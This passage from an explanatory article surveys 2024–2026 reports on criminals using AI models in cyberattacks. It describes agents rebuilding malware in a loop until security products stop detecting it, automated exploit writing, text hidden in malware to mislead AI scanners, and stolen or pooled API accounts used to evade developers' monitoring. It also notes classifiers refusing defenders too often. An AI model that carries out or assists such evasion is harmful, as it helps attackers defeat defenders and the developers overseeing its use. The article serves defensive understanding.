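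They had two families of Windows implants, a credential stealer for browsers, tools for attacking phones, a phishing platform and a console for managing the accounts they had taken over. Hackers with a collection like this used to have a recurring problem. Once a security company learned to recognise one of the programs, somebody had to change it, test it and put it back into use. GTG-20006 handed this job to AI agents, which worked in a cycle:

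1. The agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware.
2. When a product did, they worked out which part had given the program away.
3. They changed that part and rebuilt the program.
4. They repeated the process until the product no longer detected it.
5. The new version went to a disposable server, ready for victims to download.

This is detection evasion, but it includes debugging, because undetected malware is useless to the attacker if it no longer works. The table compares it with two earlier cases.

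| | STORM-0817, 2024 | PROMPTFLUX, 2025 | GTG-20006, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set off a change | A fault the operators noticed | The malware's own instructions | Detection by a security product |
| Who asked the model | The operators | The malware | Agents the operators had set up |
| Who tested the result | Presumably the operators | No test reported | The agents, at least for detection |
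| Used against victims | One related script tested on a journalist | Not as far as Google knew | Yes |

Anthropic did not disclose how many times the cycle ran, how long each round took, how often the agents failed or which security products they tested against. It wrote in one passage that the agents rebuilt the malware autonomously, and in another that "the actor used Claude" to find and change whatever a product had flagged. Both could be true if a person started some rounds and the agents started others, but the degree of automation remains uncertain.

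The hackers broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to pages that delivered malware. Microsoft had described the same method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's account makes it more likely that Anthropic understood the operation correctly, but it does not confirm what Claude did for the hackers.

### What people still decided

The operators of GTG-20006 chose the targets and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the skills, the written instructions that told Claude Code how to do each job. Across all the cases in its September report, Anthropic found that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them: whom to attack, how to make money from what they stole and whether the results were any good.

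It also warned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

Other hackers had automated the testing of attack code. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two university students, had Claude study the software of network security devices, write code to exploit possible flaws, try it on copies in a laboratory and revise the code until it worked. Anthropic reported that one such workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a single month, but did not say how many the group had confirmed.

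*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a November report by Google Threat Intelligence Group about a server that its owner had left exposed. A program on the server compared popular web applications before and after a security update, looked for the flaw that the update had fixed, wrote code to exploit it and ran the code. Google said this was the first time it had seen hackers automate both the search and the attack without a person in between, though somebody still had to set up the program. Data from victims suggested that the hackers were particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

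### What faster rework changes for defenders

Security companies have traditionally hindered attackers by publishing signatures, which are descriptions of known malware that antivirus software can look for. A signature protects customers and forces the attacker to spend time reworking the program. Anthropic argues that automated rework shifts this burden to defenders.

Suppose a new version of a piece of malware goes undetected for *D* days, and the attacker then needs *R* days to produce the next one. The attacker has an undetected version for *D* / (*D* + *R*) of the time.

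| | Rework by hand, 5 days | Rework by agents, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders need 10 days | 67% | 99% |
| Defenders need 5 days | 50% | 98% |

Working twice as fast helps defenders a lot when attackers rework their malware by hand, but it makes almost no difference when agents do the rework, because the attacker hardly ever has to wait for a new version. The defenders' remaining hope is to recognise something that agents cannot change so easily.

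Malware has to do certain things however its code is arranged. A credential stealer has to open the place where the browser keeps passwords, and an implant has to contact a server, so security software that watches for such behaviour may still catch them. The example also assumes that every rework succeeds. In practice, agents can test only against the products they have, and a change that evades one product may not evade another.

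GTG-20006 still seems to have worried about detection. Some of its malware tried to block security updates on the victim's computer so that it wouldn't receive new signatures. The hackers would have had less reason to do this if rebuilding the malware had been enough to evade detection. Anthropic wrote only that capable attackers could now outpace detection "at least in theory".

The attackers in Anthropic's cases also used familiar methods: stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched systems. Google found that automated attack tools still "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. It expected the tools to become stealthier as AI models improve.

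Defenders who use AI face a new kind of evasion. Mitchell reports that UNC6780, a criminal group, hid text in its malware to make AI security scanners fail or skip the malicious code. The group was trying to influence how a model judged the program as well as change the program's form.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

AI developers have changed their safeguards over the same period. They used to train models mainly to decide which requests to answer and which to refuse. In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a form of training based on evaluating the model's answers. It teaches the model to be as helpful as it can without giving harmful detail, and penalises more harmful answers more heavily. OpenAI reported that its models became both safer and more helpful, especially on dual-use requests.

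This helps defenders because an analyst can paste in a malicious program and get an explanation of how it works, though the model refuses to improve it. Under the older approach, the model might have refused the whole request because it contained malware.

It should also help with requests to evade detection, since code that hides a program from antivirus software is often suspicious in itself. It helps much less with ordinary debugging, where the answer may reveal no more about the program's purpose than the request does. To recognise the harm, a model has to consider the code the user supplied and, if possible, the user's earlier activity.

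An agent that repairs a program usually reads the surrounding files, the error messages and the instructions for the job, whereas a person using a chatbot may paste in only ten lines. This gives the model and any classifier more evidence. But the agent also breaks the job into hundreds of small actions, most of which look like routine programming when viewed individually.

### Detecting the malware itself

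After banning GTG-5004, the British ransomware seller, Anthropic introduced detection methods that look for the malware itself, so they should work however the user words the request. The company did not explain how the methods work or publish a success rate.

Anthropic announced these methods in August 2025. The cyber cases in its September 2026 report run from December 2025 to August 2026, so GTG-20006 was still able to have Claude modify malware after the methods were in place. The methods may have helped Anthropic find the group, but the company did not say what first drew its attention or how long the hackers had been active before it noticed them.

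If the AI developer relies on recognising known malware, it is likely to miss some, as antivirus companies do. New malware matches nothing on file, and a program that changes every few hours may not match anything either.

Google's countermeasures are even harder to assess, because it did not publish refusal rates from before and after the changes. After the cases in its February report, and after Fancy Bear's use of PROMPTSTEAL the year before, Google said it had strengthened its classifiers and the model so that Gemini could refuse similar requests. UNC795's persistence shows only that the safeguards of late 2025 had not driven the group away.

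### Classifiers on the strongest models

Classifiers can use context that a model may miss when deciding whether to refuse, and developers have put the strictest ones on their most capable models. They also raise false alarms. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.3-Codex on a deliberately hard test set, the monitor raised about 1.7 false alarms for each correct one when it checked prompts, and just over three when it checked answers. In daily use the ratios could be lower, because most conversations are easier to classify, or higher, because malicious requests are much rarer.

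The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. If the conversation is only sent to a reviewer, the user may never notice. If the answer is blocked, a programmer loses a few minutes, or perhaps several hours when an agent stops halfway through a long job. Even a short delay could matter to someone defending a network during an attack, and earlier tests had found that models refused defenders too often. I know of no published figure for how many legitimate programmers these classifiers block in practice.

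### Verified access and its weak points

Developers try to limit the effect of stricter classifiers on security professionals, the group most likely to suffer from them, by letting verified professionals apply for exemptions. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI through Daybreak. Such exemptions make stricter classifiers easier to justify. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a further announcement, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, on 3 September 2026, two days after a post on the safeguards for its Astra model.

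Some companies may be unable to use the exemption because members must generally let Anthropic keep their data, and a hobbyist who studies malware may have no proof of a profession.

A person's profession is also easier to verify than their intentions. One of the students in GTG-10007 had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking. A hacker linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting security flaws, while extorting the same companies. People like these could look respectable on an application form, which is presumably one reason Anthropic wants to keep monitoring members after it admits them.

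Anthropic reported that some groups had also looked for a way into restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, first stole keys from a vendor's test environment and then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

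### No reported attacks with Fable or Mythos

Anthropic said in September that the hackers in its cyber cases had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it had found no malicious activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. The report's only misuse case involving Fable or Mythos was illicit distillation, or using a model's answers to train another model without permission. Anthropic added that safeguards greatly reduced what the models could do in harmful cyber work.

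The finding is consistent with safeguards that work. GTG-50020's efforts show that hackers wanted stronger models, and Anthropic's investigators were looking for misuse on all its services. If hackers had been freely using the strongest models to repair malware for months, the company would have had a fair chance of noticing.

The absence of detected cases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a monitor is likely to miss a debugging request that looks like normal programming. Anthropic did not say how long these models were publicly available during the period, how many people used them, or how many suspicious requests the classifiers blocked. If the models were available only briefly, an absence of cases would be less surprising.

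Hackers may also not have needed a more capable model. GTG-20006 rebuilt its malware with models that Anthropic ranks below Fable, and fixing a certificate error does not require the best model available. If Fable's classifiers only redirect malware developers to Opus, they prevent any extra harm the developers could have done with Fable, but they don't stop them from repairing their malware. A stronger test would compare how often the same kinds of repair request succeed on each model, with the classifiers on and off.

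### Stolen keys, pooled accounts and private models

All of these measures depend on the developer knowing who is using the model, or at least on the model running where the developer can monitor it. Stolen API keys make users harder to identify. An API key is a string of characters that lets a customer's software use a model and links that use to the customer's account for billing, so anyone who steals the key can use the model through that account.

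A French-speaking activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 worked for a month using only stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. In a single session, the activist had Claude develop and debug code to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit worked on at least four sites. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations.

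Stolen keys complicate account-level enforcement, which relies on a user's history. The history belongs to an innocent company, most of whose requests are legitimate, and banning the account cuts that company off too. If the key belongs to a verified security firm, the thief might also inherit its exemptions, although this didn't happen in any of the cases Anthropic described.

Demand for stolen access was growing. According to Mitchell, Google's September report found that average marketplace prices for AI accounts had more than doubled during the year. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly used a different model, and the group's software stole customers' real Claude logins.

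Hackers can also hide their activity by using many accounts of their own. The ScopeCreep developer opened new ones by hand in 2025. A year later, Google saw one Chinese group trying out software that registers premium accounts automatically, and another using tools that pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google suggested that AI developers look for the network traces that such services leave, which would let them connect the accounts without judging each request.

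Account checks do not apply to open-weight models that hackers run themselves. In November, Google found that the exposed attack program was connected to both local and leading commercial models, so its owner could choose between them for each task. The inclusion of commercial models suggests that local ones had not yet made them unnecessary.

A refusal may not stop an operation, as a case unrelated to malware suggests. OpenAI reported in February that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described how the wider operation ran AI models on its own machines, where OpenAI could not see or block requests.
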